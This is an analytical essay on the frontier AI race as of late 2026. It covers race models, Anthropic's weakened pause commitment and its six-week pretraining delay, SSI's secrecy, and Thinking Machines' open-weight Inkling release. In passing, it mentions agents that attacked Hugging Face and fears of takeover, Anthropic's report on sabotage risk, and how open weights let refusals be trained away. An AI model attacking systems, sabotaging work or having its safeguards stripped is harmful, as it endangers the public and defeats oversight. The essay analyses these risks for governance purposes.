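In more recent models, a careful lab has some influence. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. But a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, and according to UChicago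 Harris (2026), a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. This supports part of the case for Anthropic if rivals believe the commitment, but a private lab with investors will find it harder to convince them than a government project would.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for both effects. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three labs racing, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. In the model, more labs mean more risk because each lab considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and each new lab is another rival from which it can win customers. If one of the three labs almost stops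 its capabilities research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and fitted the model to it. The increase from each extra lab also depends on assuming that newcomers start with as much computing power as the other labs, which was not true of Anthropic in 2021 and isn't true of SSI or Thinking Machines now.

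A little evidence also comes from human behavior. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and they chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. New labs nearly always start behind, so the finding may apply to them. But the participants were individuals whose choices put only themselves at risk, while a lab's risks fall mostly on other people.

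### Earlier releases

The release of ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a new lab hurrying an older one. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it then. It explained in *Core Views* that it had put safety research ahead of public release, and began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

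In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI had heard rumors of an Anthropic chatbot in the fall of 2022. OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch a chatbot within weeks, according to three people who were at the company. The staff put a chat interface on GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI already had, and ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. In her later book on OpenAI, Hao writes that Google declared a "code red" in response, and that Chinese companies and investors began to pay for very large models only after seeing ChatGPT succeed.

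The report is good evidence that Anthropic affected the release date, because it draws on several insiders and fits the order of events. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic caused the boom that followed. OpenAI's leaders also wanted to learn how people would use a chatbot, and they had a suitable model ready. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the public would probably have had a similar product within months even without the rumors.

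Anthropic also deserves some credit for holding Claude back in the summer of 2022, because releasing it then might have started the same rush sooner. But this delayed the rush less than Anthropic might have hoped, since OpenAI reacted to the mere prospect of a release. A lab can alarm its competitors even if it keeps its model private, which is a problem for SSI's plan to stay out of the race by selling nothing.

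### More money, chips and staff

Neolabs are heavily funded AI research companies started by people from the established labs. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* covers six of them. SSI has raised about $8 billion, Reflection AI about $4.6 billion, Thinking Machines at least $2 billion, Ineffable Intelligence $1.1 billion and AMI Labs about $1 billion. The sixth, Discovery Loop, had not closed its first round. The total is roughly $17 billion, of which about $10 billion went to SSI and Thinking Machines, the two founded by people from OpenAI. It excludes smaller ventures such as Periodic Labs, an AI-for-science company led by the former OpenAI researcher William Fedus and mentioned in Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.

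This is a small part of the industry's spending. Nvidia sold more than $50 billion of data-center chips in a single quarter of 2025, according to Axios. The neolabs also employ few people. SSI has about 50 and Reflection about 230. In FutureSearch's median forecasts for August 2027, each neolab has between 2 and 14 senior people from the three biggest labs.

Some of the neolabs' money and chips would also have gone to other AI companies. If investors and Nvidia had a fixed amount to give, the neolabs would be taking it from the leaders and might slow them slightly. But the neolabs probably also increase the total, because some investors want to back a famous founder early and would not otherwise buy shares in OpenAI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few,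 richer firms can afford more safety work, but when there are many, they spend the extra money in a way that makes a disaster more likely.

A founder's work can attract far more money than the founder's own company raises. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic, accuses its founders of having already sped up AI while at OpenAI. According to Hao's book, Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 with all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale and some colleagues wanted to grow more gradually. In January 2020 his group published the scaling laws, which competitors could use to estimate what they would get for their money. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he gives Amodei's group much of the responsibility.

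Hao's account supports much of this. Google had invented the Transformer, the design underlying these models, but its executives rejected a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao's account also spreads the responsibility more widely, since Altman, Sutskever and Brockman all backed the expansion. Amodei argued at the time that OpenAI should build the larger model quickly but not release it at once, so that it would have lead time for safety work. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta began pressing for similar projects.

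Ellen's charge is about what the founders did before they started their own lab, so it can't show that leaving OpenAI was a mistake. If they had stayed, they might have kept building larger models there. But the charge does give a reason to doubt their judgment about getting ahead first and using the lead for safety, a plan they later repeated at Anthropic.

### Harder agreement

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise was meant to prevent a dangerous race in the last stage of development, but it left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. When people leave a lab because they distrust its leaders,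 such a promise becomes harder to use, because each side doubts that the other is the careful one.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a chance to reunite in November 2023, but Amodei turned down both a merger and an offer of Altman's job, according to press reports at the time. Ten years earlier, Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. By 2023 the split had produced two companies with separate investors, staff and leaders. Anthropic did at least give the directors a safety-minded company to approach.

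OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. In December, the same six companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Neither SSI nor Thinking Machines had joined.

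Their absence from the accord doesn't prove that they refused to sign, and much larger companies are missing too. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the September event without signing. Their absence also matters little for now, because the accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on how fast a lab may develop its models.

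Having one fewer lab would make much more difference under an agreement to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 model of firms facing a shared risk of disaster, each firm stops if and only if its rivals do, provided the danger is high enough compared with profits. When firms can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, each waits for another to stop first. Every new lab is one more company for the others to monitor, and a secretive one such as SSI is especially hard to monitor.

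The leading labs make this argument themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that cautious labs would not fall behind. They said a pause in OpenAI's training and testing that September had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

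A new lab can also help bring about an agreement. Anthropic signed the accord, and Amodei has asked for legislation that would bind his own company. A government that can impose a rule doesn't need every lab's consent, so an extra lab adds to the work of enforcing it but can't veto it. The objection is therefore strongest while restraint remains voluntary, as it largely was in December 2026.

### Would the race be much the same anyway?

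Founders can answer all four points by saying that Google, Meta and Chinese companies would be competing with or without them. This answer works well for SSI and Thinking Machines. Axios argues that the cost of computing power favors the established companies. FutureSearch's median forecasts put SSI at the frontier in April 2031 and Thinking Machines there in January 2032, though the range for SSI runs from 2027 to 2039. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any neolab has anything serious. If rivals agree, they have little reason to hurry because of SSI or Thinking Machines.

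The reply works less well for Anthropic, which FutureSearch ranks as the top lab of 2026 and which entered when the field was much smaller. In Gan's model, the third lab raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, the fourth by only 6, and the fifth not at all, because by then the labs are already going as fast as the model allows. The exact figures don't matter much, but an early entrant probably changes a race more than a late one. Hao's history supports this, since Google and the Chinese companies were not yet racing at full speed in 2021.

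The reply also weakens the safety case, because a lab too small to speed up its rivals will usually be too small to improve their precautions or to reach powerful AI first. Anthropic can't easily claim both that it changed other labs' safety practices and that it had no effect on how fast they moved.

### A break-even example

Invented numbers can illustrate how the benefit of a careful lab might compare with the harm from added racing. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% without the new lab. The new lab has a 25% chance of leading when powerful AI arrives, and would halve the risk if it led. The risk is then 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 5%, or 8.75%.

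Suppose the lab's arrival also makes everyone race harder, which raises the risk by the same proportion whoever leads. The benefit disappears when that increase reaches 10/8.75 − 1, or about 14%. If the lab's example also cuts its rivals' risk by a tenth, the risk before added racing is 0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 5%, or 8%, and the increase needed to cancel the benefit rises to 25%.

The break-even doesn't depend on the 10% starting figure, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still use the same test. They need to estimate the lab's chance of leading, how much safer it would be in the lead, how much safer it makes its rivals, and how much racing it adds. If the first lab's chance of leading were 5% instead of 25%, and it had no good influence on its rivals, an increase in risk of less than 3% would cancel its benefit.

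## Whether the labs kept to their founding reasons

The safety case for a new lab depends on its founders keeping their priorities once they need money, staff and chips. Anthropic is the best test because it has sold the most, competed hardest and written down the most rules. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab are younger, and SSI has published very little to judge it by.

### Anthropic moves to the front

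In *Core Views*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it usually did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A month later, TechCrunch reported on a pitch in which the company sought billions of dollars to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic argued in the pitch that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The two documents don't quite contradict each other, since a lab can build a powerful model without telling rivals how. But Anthropic told the public much less than it told investors about its ambition to be among the leading labs.

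In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models on most of the usual tests. This started an argument, because some people in the AI safety community had understood from Anthropic's leaders that the company would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic had never published such a rule, so the dispute was over what people remembered from private conversations, and supporters who had relied on that understanding had no way to enforce it.

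By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was one of the leading AI labs. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* described OpenAI as "racing intensely" with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 46.8%. Both companies were publicizing how much their models sped up their research. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, and OpenAI was preparing one too. Nolan wrote that both seemed to be struggling to balance safety research against building models that would win over developers and impress investors.

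### The promise to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was supposed to withstand this kind of pressure. The company has revised it repeatedly, and the most important changes are to the rule on pausing.

| Version | In force from | What it provided if safeguards fell behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | A pause in training, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Still a pause, but Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same danger threshold without equivalent ones |
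| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | No promise, but a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |

The first version required the pause only "implicitly", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Its emergency exception was narrow, and Williams and Freund explain that it covered cases such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version's exception covered ordinary competition, although Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act if it used the exception. From October 2024, the pause therefore depended on what rivals did, and the company did little to correct people who thought it was unconditional.

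Smaller changes also tended to loosen Anthropic's safety commitments. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard to no longer cover threats from sophisticated insiders, eight days before putting that standard into force with Claude Opus 4. Disclosing the lapses counts in the company's favor, since outsiders would probably never have found them.

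The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A less obvious reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

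That incentive was becoming a practical problem. One threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Although Anthropic did some of the work anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it removed the rule just as complying was about to become a burden.

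In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, including on some models it uses only internally, and a public list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. It has met some of these goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. It kept its existing protections and promised to try to match any rival's better ones at similar cost. It dropped its own promise to protect its models against theft by the most capable governments, and now only recommends that the whole industry do so.

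Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also point out that by pausing, Anthropic would have sent the world a signal that it does not send by reporting that the risk is unacceptable and deciding to go ahead. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the commitments as broken.

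The critics are right about the promise, even if Williams and Freund are right that the new policy is more honest. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected a lab founded on safety to stop when its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. The policy had to withstand competition, so competition is a poor excuse for dropping the pause. It may still have been a good reason to drop it if falling behind would have put less careful people in the lead.

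### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, described the same pressure from the inside. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He announced his departure on Tuesday, September 8, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), though Nolan gives the day as Monday. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

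His evidence is narrower than the publicity suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure but did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he couldn't say much about how it had changed since 2021. But he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he criticized OpenAI just as harshly while still holding shares in it.

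The senior colleagues who replied had more to lose, so their replies are stronger evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both described a company that takes the danger seriously but carries on because it expects others to, as the first premise of its founding argument would lead one to expect.

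### The call to slow down and the six-week delay

Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The outside evaluators he promised to embed at Anthropic had begun work by the end of November.

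On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

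Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic has postponed one training run while the rest of its research continues. Both men could be right, since six weeks might use up a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

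A less noticed measure may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently support each other.

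Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Olle Häggström, who had compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, wrote that Amodei's offer amounted to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he wants AI development to stop.

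Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Moving 100 people is harder to explain that way. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, so a visible act of caution was also useful to the company.

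The delay is still evidence that the founders' priorities survive to some extent. In February Anthropic had argued that restraining itself alone made little sense, but in November it restrained itself alone anyway, with no rule requiring it. However, Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, so people who rely on it are relying on Amodei's judgment, as they were before the company had a policy.

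In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and that this draws other labs into both races. He says Amodei admits this, but Amodei admits only that being ahead speeds up the field. The rest of the criticism is fair. Amodei himself writes in his essay that the race to the top works to some extent from second place, and Anthropic has not chosen to be second.

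### Safe Superintelligence

SSI planned to avoid these pressures by having nothing to sell, and it has kept to that plan. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* found that SSI had released no model, product or paper in the 28 months after its founding. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said a model was about to appear, but none did. FutureSearch puts the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything before 2027 at 8%, and the chance of it staying silent through 2028 at 42%.

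SSI still needs money, chips and staff. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, and SSI turned it down. Daniel Gross, its co-founder and chief executive, then left for Meta on June 29. Sutskever took over as chief executive, with Daniel Levy as president, and told staff and investors that SSI would stay independent, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*. SSI has about 50 people and can't lose many like Gross, but it did stay independent when it had the chance to sell.

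The chips came from Nvidia, which announced an investment in SSI in July 2026. The deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform and should increase its computing power by an "order of magnitude", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

Sources disagree about how much SSI has raised in total. SiliconANGLE gives more than $7 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. FutureSearch reaches $8 billion by adding $1 billion from September 2024, $2 billion from April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia. The $8 billion figure is the best supported because FutureSearch lists the rounds, though the Nvidia amount is approximate.

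Sutskever has also softened his view of the straight shot. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a straight shot would involve releasing the AI gradually, and that people benefit from seeing powerful AI before it becomes overwhelming. The interview came out in November 2025, eight months before the Nvidia deal. FutureSearch misdates it to July 2026, which would suggest that Nvidia's money changed his mind. Other investors may have influenced him, and Globes cites estimates that some of them are pressing for progress toward a product, but his argument also makes sense on safety grounds.

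Outsiders still can't check SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities. They can find out how many employees it has, how much funding and roughly how many chips, but not whether its safety work is excellent or has barely begun. SSI has published no tests, no safety policy setting out when it would stop, and no description of its methods. Nvidia says it invested after getting rare access to SSI's secret research and seeing real progress. But Nvidia was judging an investment, and Globes expects Nvidia to earn the money back by selling processors to SSI.

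Secrecy does have a safety benefit, since rivals can't copy methods that SSI doesn't publish. Embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has let in could inspect SSI without making its methods public. Sutskever seems open to outside restraint in principle. In July 2026 he supported *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. He said this "works only if it is done internationally".

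### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines lost senior people quickly. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, had left for Meta. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, were returning. None of the three was known mainly for safety work, so their departures are better evidence of how hard it is for a new lab to keep people than of its priorities. Murati still led the company in September, when it was negotiating a funding round of $1 billion or more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*.

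Thinking Machines Lab has kept its promise of openness. On July 15, 2026, it released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch, with the full weights available to download. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them at a time, and works with text, images and audio. The company's *Inkling* (2026) acknowledges that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and presents it as a good base for customers to adapt. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, points out that the open weights set the model apart from the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

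The release also shows a conflict in the company's safety promise between preventing misuse and preserving users' freedom. Thinking Machines measured Inkling's safety before launch, but in one demonstration it asked the model to retrain itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it and checked the result. This change was harmless, but someone with the weights could use similar methods to train away a refusal to help with a cyberattack, and safety tests on the original model don't cover altered copies.

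The added danger from Inkling is probably small for now. The Chinese open-weights model GLM 5.2 scored 1275 on a web-development leaderboard that Thinking Machines cites, and Inkling scored 1257, so people who wanted a capable model to alter already had one. This would change if Thinking Machines reached the frontier, which it said at launch it wanted to do.

Dina (2026) reports in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* that Murati warned in June 2026 that the AI industry has too few structural checks. Her own company is a fair example, because outsiders can examine the open weights it has released but have no say over what it trains next.

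### Rules, no products and openness

Anthropic's promise to pause did not hold under the pressure its rules were written to withstand. The main weakness of the rules was that Anthropic could rewrite them. It has since given a little more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This makes problems harder to hide, but neither the trust nor the reviewers gained the power to order a pause.

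SSI has no customers to pressure it because it has refused to sell products. That refusal gives it less protection from investors, who have waited more than two years and can be expected to want a return. SSI has also not yet faced the hardest choice, which would come if it were running out of money and had a very capable model that it doubted was safe.

Openness has been the easiest founding reason to keep to so far. Inkling was not the best model available, so Thinking Machines gave up little by releasing its weights, and the release helped sell its customization service. Commercial pressure will test this commitment if the company builds a model that would earn much more if it stayed closed. If that model were also dangerous, keeping it closed might be safer, and Thinking Machines would have to break its promise of openness to keep its promise about misuse.
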